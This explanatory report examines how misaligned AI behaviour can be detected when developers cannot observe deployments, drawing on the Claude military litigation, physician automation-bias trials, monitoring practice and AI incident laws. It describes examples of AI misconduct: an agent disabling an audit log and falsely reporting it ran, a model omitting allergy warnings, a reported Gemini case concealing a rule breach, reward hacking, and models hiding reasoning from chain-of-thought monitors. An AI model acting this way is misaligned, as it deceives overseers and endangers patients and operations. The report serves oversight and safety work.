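# Detecting misaligned AI behaviour in deployments the developer cannot observe

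## What a developer can and cannot see after a model is deployed

A large language model consists of a file of numbers, called weights, and software that uses them to turn an input (a prompt) into text or actions on a computer. The developer, the organisation that trained the model, can keep the weights on its own machines and sell access to the model, or it can hand over a copy. A deployer is an organisation that runs the model for its own staff, such as a hospital or a military command. Some deployers run their copy where the developer receives no prompts, outputs or monitoring data. Such an unobserved deployment may be on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks, or on a server in a hospital basement.

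Developers test models before release and keep monitoring them afterwards on their own services. When they cannot observe a deployment, they have only the pre-release tests. If the model does something harmful there, the developer finds out only if someone with access reports it or the same behaviour appears somewhere the developer can observe. Drug companies have a similar problem because they do not observe the patients who take their drugs. After the thalidomide disaster of the early 1960s, several countries began to collect doctors' reports of suspected side effects, and regulators later built comparable systems for vaccines and medical devices. These systems are the nearest existing precedent for AI, and they have run long enough for researchers to measure how much they miss.

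### Misaligned behaviour, error and misuse

Behaviour is misaligned when the model pursues something other than what its developer and legitimate users intend. Suppose a model drafts hospital discharge summaries, and one goes out without the patient's penicillin allergy. The model may have misread the allergy on a blurred scan, which would be an error in attempting the right task. A doctor who feared a malpractice claim may have told the model to leave the allergy out, which would be misuse. Or training may have rewarded the model for drafts that doctors signed without changes, and the model may have learned to omit whatever might delay a signature, including allergy warnings, which make doctors stop and check. Only the last case is misaligned behaviour, but the summary looks the same in all three.

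Suppose a military command tells an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) to install security patches on several hundred servers overnight. If the agent patches the wrong server, it has made an error. If an officer uses it to read a colleague's mail, the officer is misusing it. If the agent switches off the audit log because logging slows the job, and then reports that logging ran all night, it is misaligned. Nobody asked it to switch off the log, and the false report keeps people who would object from finding out.

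The remedy for a failure depends on whether it came from the equipment, the people using the system, or the model itself. A hospital can replace a bad scanner, and a military command can discipline an officer, without the developer's help. A misaligned tendency is in the model's weights, so every copy probably has it, including copies at sites where nobody has noticed anything. Usually only the developer can retrain the model for everyone.

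Other terms describe harm without regard to motive. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. Medicine also uses the term adverse event for harm that occurs during use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. This means a nurse can report a rash on the day it appears and leave the question of cause to people who have seen more cases. Misaligned behaviour only partly overlaps with these categories. The agent that switched off the audit log may have harmed nobody that night, in which case a system that collects only reports of harm would not record it. AI laws define reportable incidents in their own ways.

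### Four ways to deploy a model

How much a developer can learn depends mostly on who runs the computers and the safeguards around the model. Four arrangements cover most cases.

| Arrangement | What reaches the developer | What the developer can change |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | Prompts, outputs and safeguard alerts, within the limits of customer contracts | The model, the filters and each customer's access, at any time |
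| A government cloud where the developer runs its safeguards | Results from the developer's classifiers, and what its security-cleared staff see | The classifiers, and the model version on offer |
| A copy that the customer runs, on an air-gapped network or otherwise | Whatever the customer chooses to send | Nothing in the running copy; the developer can offer a replacement |
| Openly published weights | Download counts, public posts, and messages from users who choose to write | Nothing; the developer can publish a new version and hope that users adopt it |

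Even on its own service, a developer cannot keep every conversation, because some business customers negotiate contracts that require immediate deletion. An automated filter can still check these conversations as they happen, but employees cannot reread them a month later when a pattern starts to look suspicious.

A developer may be unable to see how a customer uses its model even when the model runs on a large cloud provider's machines, if any monitoring is left to the provider or the customer. This was the case in the best-documented military deployment.

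### What Anthropic could see of Claude on military systems

The documentation exists because of a lawsuit. In late 2025 the US Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The case raised the factual question of whether Anthropic could watch or interfere with Claude inside military systems. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 2026) gives the undisputed answers.

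The Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic provides the model to the Department or to a main contractor and cannot view the Department's prompts. A monitoring program records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot block a request or affect what the model does. Anthropic has no access to the scores, so they are useful only if someone on the government's side reads them. On the commercial version of Claude, by contrast, safeguards detect in real time activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and sometimes intervene.

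Anthropic's usage policy for the Department is also a contractual limit that the company has no technical means to enforce. Anthropic would have had no direct way of knowing if an office had used Claude for mass surveillance, or if Claude had behaved in misaligned ways. Judge Lin listed as undisputed that models like Claude can produce responses that diverge from their trainers' goals, and that this risk rises when a model acts with little or no supervision. Outside the contract dispute, the only feedback Anthropic received from its government customers about Claude's performance was praise, which it could not check against any logs.

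A deployed copy of Claude also does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To change the behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. A copy on a classified network will not pick up new tendencies in its weights, but it keeps any it arrived with, and the tasks and tools around it do change. A tendency that no test revealed in the first month could appear in the ninth, when someone first connects the model to a new database.

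Before a new Claude model goes into use, the cloud providers and the Department test it themselves. They give it prompts that mimic real work and compare its behaviour with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic does not perform or supervise these evaluations, but it responds to feedback and requests. Knowledge is therefore split between Anthropic, which knows how it trained the model and what odd behaviour turned up along the way, and the Department, which knows what the work looks like.

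Much of this account comes from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic was accused of keeping a back door, so it had every reason to deny having one, but the government had just as strong a reason to rebut him and did not. Under Secretary Emil Michael said in a declaration on 17 March that Anthropic might well alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk in model updates. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern", and they eventually relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing themselves. This account has therefore been tested in public more than most facts about classified AI. It covers only one developer and one family of models, however, and another vendor's contract can be quite different.

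### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes the agreement for classified work that the company reached on 27 February 2026. The model is deployed only in the cloud, and OpenAI runs the "safety stack", the layers of safeguards around it. These include classifiers, programs that sort prompts or outputs into acceptable and suspect, which OpenAI can update. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the government, and cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI argues that this arrangement lets it verify for itself that nobody crosses its red lines, which are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. It says other labs, by contrast, had relied mainly on usage policies.

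On paper this closes much, but not all, of the gap that the California court described. OpenAI built its case around forbidden uses, which are misuse by people, and a classifier for surveillance requests cannot be expected to flag a model that quietly drops an allergy warning or falsifies a log. The cleared alignment researchers could look for such behaviour, but the company did not say what records they read, how many of them there are, or whether they may share findings with the uncleared colleagues who train the next model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly dismissed the arrangement in an internal memo as "safety theater". He was a rival in a bitter dispute, and neither his verdict nor OpenAI's description is independent evidence of how well the monitoring works.

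The arrangement also covers only some deployments. OpenAI does not supply models to run on edge devices, such as vehicles or drones in the field, and it counts this exclusion as a safeguard against autonomous weapons. The Department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, are not covered without a new agreement. A military command that needs a model on a disconnected ship still needs its own copy, which the developer cannot observe.

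### The security case for keeping vendors out

One reason to exclude a developer is secrecy. Prompts on a classified network can reveal targets, sources and plans, and a feed of them to the developer's offices would be valuable to any foreign intelligence service. The litigation over Claude centred on a different fear, that a vendor with influence over a model could use it against the customer.

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes. Judge Lin held the designation under the older one unlawful because Congress wrote it to cover sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she found no basis to suspect Anthropic of that. The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld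 that designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on 25 September 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute about an overseas operation had left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

The California record contains one such case. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The refusals were not misaligned behaviour by the definition above, because the model was applying limits its developer intended, but a user would have found them hard to distinguish from misaligned behaviour.

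Anthropic had told the appeals court that it has no back door or remote "kill switch". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reported that the majority's argument did not depend on either. The majority reasoned that Anthropic influences how Claude behaves whenever it trains a successor, and that the military will need those successors because it cannot make do with models "trapped in amber". It read the statute as covering what Anthropic does, whatever its motives, and did not accuse the company of bad intentions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented and would have limited "manipulate" to subversive and deceptive acts, which would exclude openly enforcing a contract term.

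Opinion outside the court divided along the same line. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief for the government, objected to the earlier California ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), arguing that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in the middle of operations. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had backed Anthropic, argued in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (CCIA, 2026) that the appeals ruling turns a protection against foreign espionage into a means of coercing ordinary contractors. The ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the court probably will, because it has reversed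 three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

Seeing what a model does and controlling it are separate powers. A developer that could only read a log of suspicious outputs could not disable a model during an operation. The majority's concern with control is therefore no argument against such a log, although secrecy still is. Correcting a model is harder to separate from controlling it, because a developer that learned of a misaligned tendency would remove it by training a new version, which is the channel of influence the majority treated as the risk. The Department would have to trust the repair or test it thoroughly.

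Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the oral argument, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao raised the Pentagon's concern that nobody can readily see inside Claude. In California the government conceded that this is no more true of Claude than of any other "black box" model. This opacity is a fair reason to be wary of whoever trained the model, but also a reason to doubt that a deployer can judge strange behaviour without the people who know how the training went.

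Asking contractors how a model is being used also carries a risk for the developer. Michael justified the designation partly on the ground that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had confirmed to the Department that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael identified no step Anthropic took to stop it. Such questions are one of the few ways a developer without logs can learn about its model's use, and vendors who followed the case will probably ask fewer of them.

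### Why hospitals run their own copies

Hospitals keep developers out for more ordinary reasons, most obviously privacy. In the United States, a hospital must sign a contract under the health privacy law HIPAA before an outside company may handle identifiable patient records on its behalf. European Union law puts health data in a special category with extra conditions. When the model runs on the hospital's own server, the records stay in the building and much of that legal work is unnecessary. The hospital also decides when the model changes. It can test one set of weights on its own notes and keep using exactly those weights, whereas a developer may retire or replace a rented model on its own schedule.

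Since 2025 hospitals have had capable open-weight models to choose from. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January of that year, and hospitals across China soon installed it on their own servers. In May Google released MedGemma, a family of open-weight models for medical text and images. In August OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, which fits on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor, which a mid-sized hospital can afford.

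A developer that publishes open weights may not know that a given hospital has its model, whereas Anthropic at least knows that the Department of War has Claude. Download counts are a poor measure of use, because one download could supply a hospital group with thousands of staff or go to a student who never opens the file. Hospitals and their software suppliers can also retrain the model on local notes. If the altered model misbehaves, the developer has no copy to examine, and it may be unclear whether the fault came from the original training or was added later.

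### From an event to a correction

The maker of a product can learn about events it cannot see in two broad ways. Spontaneous reporting, also called passive surveillance, relies on people to notice events and report them. It is cheap and can pick up problems nobody thought to look for, but busy people may not recognise that something is wrong or take the time to report it. Active surveillance means searching for events in records, samples or tests, without waiting for someone to suspect a problem and report it. For example, a hospital might check every hundredth AI-written summary against the patient's chart. Someone has to pay for these checks and choose in advance what to look for. In a deployment the developer cannot observe, only the deployer can give the checker access.

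With spontaneous reporting, an event must pass through several steps before anyone repairs the model, and the losses compound. If half of the events that reach each of the first three steps below get through it, one in eight reaches somebody who could act on it.

1. **Noticing.** A person on site, or a program that reads the logs, picks up that something went wrong.
2. **Reporting.** That person writes it down and sends it to someone whose job is to receive it.
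3. **Routing.** The report gets from the deployer to the developer or a regulator, past whatever privacy or secrecy rules stand in between.
4. **Classification.** A reader works out which model and version the report concerns, and whether it looks like error, misuse or misaligned behaviour.
5. **Statistical detection.** Analysts compare many reports and look for a signal, a pattern which suggests that the model may be the cause and which deserves investigation.
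6. **Confirmation.** The developer reproduces the behaviour on its own copy and establishes why it happens.
7. **Correction.** The developer trains a replacement or devises a workaround, and every deployer with an affected copy installs it.

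## How people and logs on site notice misaligned behaviour

Before anyone can report a misaligned act, someone at the site has to notice that an output or action was wrong and that the model was responsible. A nurse who finds a penicillin allergy missing from a discharge summary will probably blame the doctor who signed it, unless she knows that a model drafted the summary. Other people can decide later whether the model made an error or was misaligned, but they will need evidence from the site. The form of the failure affects both how likely people are to notice it and what evidence remains.

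### Visible failures

Some failures interrupt the work, such as when a model refuses a request, produces gibberish or deletes a folder that a colleague needs. Users notice nearly all of these failures, and an error message, a missing file or a screenshot can serve as evidence. But staff often treat them as ordinary software faults and rephrase the request or restart the program. The only record of the failure is then in the log, if the site keeps one.

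Misaligned behaviour will seldom be this obvious. During training, graders score a model's outputs and mark down any misconduct they notice. Training therefore tends to remove that misconduct and leave what the graders missed, which a busy user is likely to miss too.

### Plausible wrong answers

A wrong answer in fluent prose looks like a right one, so to notice the error the reader has to check the answer against the patient's chart, a guideline or their own knowledge. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, makes readers less likely to check. Two recent experiments measured how often physicians accept wrong advice from a language model.

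*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians saw unaltered recommendations, and the other half saw a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. Assessors who did not know each physician's group scored diagnostic reasoning at 84.9% on average in the group with unaltered advice and 73.3% in the group with planted errors. The physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

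These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the second group contained no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those, the 14-point gap in top diagnoses becomes about 29 points on the flawed cases. Not all of this gap is automation bias, because the comparison group received good advice, and some physicians in the other group may have missed a diagnosis only because nobody suggested it to them.

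Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this difficulty by recording what each physician thought before seeing the model's answer. They recruited 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries and gave each 16 questions. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw an answer from an assistant built on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model of the kind a hospital could run itself. The assistant cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians judged whether each citation supported the assistant's answer and could then change their own. None of the errors in the assistant's answers had been planted.

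The assistant raised physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the assistant offered a wrong one. Physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of these 48 (35%). They did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one of the assistant's citations supported the wrong answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. These numbers are small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

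The published counts imply that the physician and the assistant both started out wrong in another 44 decisions, and the physician did not reach the right answer in any of them. In total, the assistant was wrong in 92 decisions, and physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of these, about a third. This is not an exact recognition rate, because physicians may have distrusted the assistant in some of the other decisions and settled on a different wrong answer. But it is a better guide to what a hospital would notice than the 65% rate at which physicians kept answers that were already right, because people consult a model most when they are unsure.

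Explanations of an AI's recommendations may not help much. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Physicians in an experiment know that someone is studying their decisions, and the Pakistani trial allowed them more than twelve minutes a case. A doctor signing thirty summaries at the end of a shift will probably catch fewer errors. But a real patient may fail to improve, which gives the doctor a second chance to notice a mistake. Neither experiment involved a misaligned model. If training had rewarded a model for answers that doctors accept, its wrong answers would tend to be convincing, and the citation results suggest that doctors would overrule it less often.

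Even a doctor who overrules the model may not recognise the error as an incident. She corrects the draft and moves on, and the only record of the near miss is the difference between the draft and the signed version, if the software keeps both. Fewer reports are filed as a result, because no one considers whether to file one.

### Omissions

Omissions from a summary are hard to notice because the reader has to know what the summary should have contained, and people use summaries to avoid reading the source.

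In a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Elham Asgari and colleagues measured omissions and hallucinations (false or fabricated statements that a model presents as fact) in language models' summaries of medical text. The hallucination rate was 1.5%, and 44% of the hallucinations were major, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or management if left uncorrected. The models omitted 3.5% of the sentences containing relevant clinical information, and 17% of these omissions were major. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs cites their results in its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

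In a note of 30 sentences, a hallucination rate of 1.5% per sentence would produce about one major hallucination in every five notes. A careful reader may catch it because the false sentence is in the note. Omissions were more common than hallucinations but less likely to be major, and a reader can find one only by going back to the consultation or the chart. Both rates depend on the prompt and the model, and models have improved since the study, so a hospital cannot assume the study's rates apply to its own system.

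These figures describe ordinary errors, but a misaligned omission would look the same. If a model had learned to leave out allergy warnings because they delay a signature, each missing warning would pass for one of the few per cent of sentences that models drop anyway. The misalignment would be detectable only as a pattern, such as warnings being left out far more often than equally important facts that do not delay the signature. Finding that pattern requires the source documents and drafts from more patients than any single doctor sees.

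### Conduct the model does not disclose

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps and then send its user a short message saying the work is done. The user sees the result and the message. If the agent broke a rule along the way and didn't mention it, the evidence is in the records of its actions and perhaps in its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act.

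*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a case in which the model's chain of thought revealed misbehaviour that its message to the user concealed. The model was running in an agent from an official Google tutorial when a software tool returned something unexpected. In its chain of thought, the model identified an explicit rule and a way to comply, which was to refuse safely. It broke the rule anyway, concealed this in its message to the user, and discussed the concealment in its chain of thought. A user who read only the message would have had no reason to suspect anything.

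An agent's own writing does not always show that it took an improper shortcut. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested agents on machine-learning tasks that contained optional shortcuts, to measure how often they would reward hack, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Two automated judges agreed that 681 runs were reward hacking. In 404 of these (59.3%), the agent identified the shortcut in writing or questioned whether the method was valid. In 291 of the 404, it presented the shortcut as a successful strategy, so a reader would have needed enough knowledge to recognise the problem. In the other 277 runs, the agent at most mentioned general worries such as overfitting.

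Training can make such admissions rarer without making the conduct rarer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected a model's written reasoning at Google. The figures, published in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), come from a small training run that was not part of any production model, so they do not describe Gemini 4 Argon itself. During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

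Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model mentioned 89 and did not mention 11. By the end there would be 126, of which it mentioned 80 and did not mention 46. Someone who counted only the shortcuts it mentioned would have seen a fall of about 10% and concluded that the model was improving.

A deployer cannot tell from its own logs whether a model was trained against its chain of thought, and the developer may learn of it late. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for doing this by accident more than once. It warns that misleading reasoning can make deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional, but notes that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on reading the chain of thought. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, pointed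 out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, and that nobody knew this at its release because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist. Copies of a model may run on closed networks for months before the developer discovers such a trait.

Newer models will probably make the problem worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it does write. OpenAI expects the chain of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar trend in its own tests.

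A deployer should keep the chain of thought but should not treat the absence of anything suspicious in it as proof of good conduct. Records of actions are harder to falsify, provided the agent cannot alter them. If an agent switches off an audit log at 01:10 and reports in the morning that logging ran all night, the gap in the log contradicts the report, whatever the agent wrote in its chain of thought. An agent that administers servers may have permission to delete their logs, so the site needs to copy each log entry, as it is written, to a separate machine that the agent cannot reach.

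### Local logs and automated monitors

A useful log holds the prompt, the output, any chain of thought, each action the agent took, the user, the time and the exact model version. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) also lists changes to the task or the agent's permissions, and records of who approved what. These help an investigator see where the system departed from its intended operation and whether a decision by the deployer contributed.

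Few people will read such logs unprompted, so companies that provide AI systems use software to read them first. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of monitoring. Fast classifiers check inputs and outputs in real time, slower and more thorough ones examine whatever the fast ones flagged, and other monitors periodically search the accumulated logs for failures that the rest missed. The monitor for an agent is often another AI model that reads its actions and reasoning. The developer runs all of these layers on its own service, but a hospital that downloads open weights has to install and pay for each one itself. If the hospital can afford only one model, it may use a second copy of that model to check the first, and the copy may well miss the same failures.

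Monitors also produce false alarms, which far outnumber the real cases when misconduct is rare. Suppose a hospital's model writes 2,000 summaries a day and one in 5,000 contains a misaligned omission. A monitor that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the sound summaries will raise about 20 false alerts a day and a true one every three days. Staff would have to check about 60 alerts against patients' charts to find one real case. After a few weeks, they may stop checking carefully or set the monitor to flag fewer summaries.

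People remain important even where monitoring is good. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study by Yan and colleagues (2025) of incidents in generative-AI cloud services, in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Cloud companies employ engineers to build monitors and respond to alerts at any hour, and many of their incidents are outages or slow responses, which software can detect easily, so a hospital with one server will probably depend on people for a larger share. The 38.3% is a share of detected incidents only and doesn't show how many went undetected.

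The people who check the alerts need to understand both the work and the model. A systems administrator can see that an agent opened a file but may not know that a missing drug interaction is dangerous. A pharmacist would recognise the danger but doesn't know how to read an agent's log. On a classified network, the people checking alerts also need a security clearance and a reason to see the material. The risk scores that the Department of War's monitoring program records for Claude are of little use without such people, who are also needed for active surveillance of the logs.

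Deployers have reasons to delete logs. A hospital's prompts contain patients' histories, so a log is a second store of sensitive records for the hospital to protect. Sidhu and colleagues note that logging raises privacy concerns even when an organisation removes or replaces the names. But deleting logs makes misaligned behaviour harder to detect. Without the prompt, nobody can establish whether a doctor told the model to leave out the allergy, and so whether the omission was misuse or misaligned behaviour. Running the model again is a poor substitute, because most systems choose their words partly at random and the patient's record may have changed. If someone spots a pattern in the ninth month, investigators cannot search the logs from the first eight to find out when it began or which other patients it affected.

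### Unlabelled AI text at Veterans Affairs

An organisation can also lose track of which documents a model helped to write. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools that they may use with patient information, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Staff can paste the output into a patient's health record, and the inspector general found no label or tag to identify the text later. Neither tool ran on an air-gapped network.

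Staff were using the tools for clinical work. The inspector general examined 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another and classed 79 as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summaries. The department had no way to measure total clinical use, so it could not have calculated an error rate even if it had known the number of errors.

The inspector general then searched the system where staff report medical errors and near misses. It receives about 180,000 submissions a year, but the search found no mention of AI. The tools very probably contributed to some errors, given the rates that Asgari and colleagues measured. The health administration's lead on AI and patient safety explained that a patient safety manager may file an event according to what happened to the patient, such as a wrong dose, and never record that a chat tool played a part. The manager may not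 know that a tool was involved, and without a label, nothing in the patient's record would show it.

The department could have done more, as it already did for a similar product. It was piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to consultations and drafts notes, and had classed it as "high-impact", a category that requires testing before use and monitoring afterwards. It did not put the chat tools in this category, although staff used them for much the same task. Its AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and emphasised each user's responsibility. The inspector general rejected the comparison because a chat tool, unlike a search engine, writes new text that can go straight into a record.

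An earlier memorandum, VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026), warned that the health administration had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. In response, the administration's patient safety centre planned to add an AI category to the reporting system and teach staff to recognise and report events involving AI. The administration aims to bring AI risks into its existing safety programmes by April 2027. The new category will help only when the person filing the report knows that a model was involved. For text that staff have already pasted into records, the remaining evidence is whatever the chat tools' logs preserve, and a hospital that runs an offline copy of a tool has no vendor to ask for those logs.

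## What AI incident laws require of developers and deployers

Suppose a pharmacist discovers that an AI model left an allergy warning out of a discharge summary. Whether anyone must tell the developer depends on where the hospital is, how the law classifies the tool and whether a patient was harmed. The main AI-specific reporting duties are in the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

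The AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider, the organisation that places an AI system or model on the market, or puts a system into service, under its own name. The provider of a system is often not the developer of the model inside it. For example, a software company that uses another firm's model to build a tool for sorting emergency patients is the provider of that tool. The tool would be high-risk. This class covers listed sensitive uses, such as emergency triage and hiring, and products that already need independent safety checks, such as many medical devices.

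| Duty | Who must report | Trigger | Recipient | Time limit | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer of a high-risk system | The deployer identifies a serious incident | The provider, then the importer or distributor and the national authority | Immediately | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | A serious incident with an established or reasonably likely link to the system | The national authority or, for some systems, the EU's AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | August 2026, on paper |
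| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Relevant information about a serious incident | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
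| RAISE Act | Large developer of frontier models | The developer determines that such an incident occurred | New York State | 72 hours | 2027 |

### Duties under the AI Act

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as it has stood since July 2026. Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads, even indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, to a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or to serious harm to property or the environment. As Sidhu and colleagues point out, this definition leaves out near misses, so it would not cover the agent that switched off the audit log and harmed nobody. But the definition does not depend on why the system failed, so a hospital can report a death without first deciding whether the model erred or was misaligned.

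Article 26(5) also imposes duties before an incident occurs. If a deployer has reason to think that a high-risk system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and tell the authority and either the provider or the distributor. This could cover a pattern of missing warnings that has not yet hurt anyone.

Suppose a triage tool sends a patient with a heart attack to the waiting room, where she dies, and a doctor later realises that the tool caused the delay. The hospital must immediately inform the provider, then the authority. The provider must report as soon as it suspects that the tool caused the death, and no later than ten days after becoming aware of the incident. It can send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate, and warn the authority before altering the system in a way that could obscure the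 cause. The authority then has seven days to act. All these time limits start when somebody becomes aware of the incident, and the Act sets no deadline for noticing it.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Deployers may supply this data, but the article gives providers no right to deployers' logs. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) observes that the article also doesn't specify how to analyse the data. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as privacy law, says otherwise. A deployer may therefore delete logs before anyone notices a pattern of misaligned behaviour in them.

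Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report relevant information about them, even if they publish the model's weights openly. A general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk by default if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Mengesha and colleagues note that the article does not bind deployers.

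### Dates and guidance after the Digital Omnibus

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the deployer's duties in Article 26. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. According to the recitals, delays to technical standards and national supervisory arrangements made compliance more burdensome than expected.

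Articles 72 and 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, as scheduled. But the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so providers probably have little or nothing to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply, the Act will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital that installs an offline triage tool in early 2027 and never updates it may therefore never have to report anything under the Act.

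The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published it. Guidance on the monitoring plans that Article 72 requires is due by 2 September 2027. Providers of general-purpose models have a separate reporting template, and according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

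The Omnibus also changed where some reports go. A company that develops both the model and the system generally reports to the AI Office, which passes the information to a national authority. Medical devices and other regulated products are exceptions.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Most of the critical safety incidents it lists involve actual harm, such as death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model or from theft of or tampering with its weights. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage.

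The law also covers a model that deceives its developer, even if nobody gets hurt. This is the closest any of the three laws comes to a duty to report misaligned behaviour as such. According to the conditions Sidhu and colleagues quote, the deception counts only if the model uses it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

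An agent that disables a military command's audit log and lies about it has deceived the deployer, but the developer had no monitoring on that network for the agent to subvert. A lawyer might argue that limits trained into the weights are also the developer's controls, but would still have to show that one night without a log materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The provision therefore fits a model that evades monitoring on its developer's own service much better than one that misbehaves on a network the developer does not monitor.

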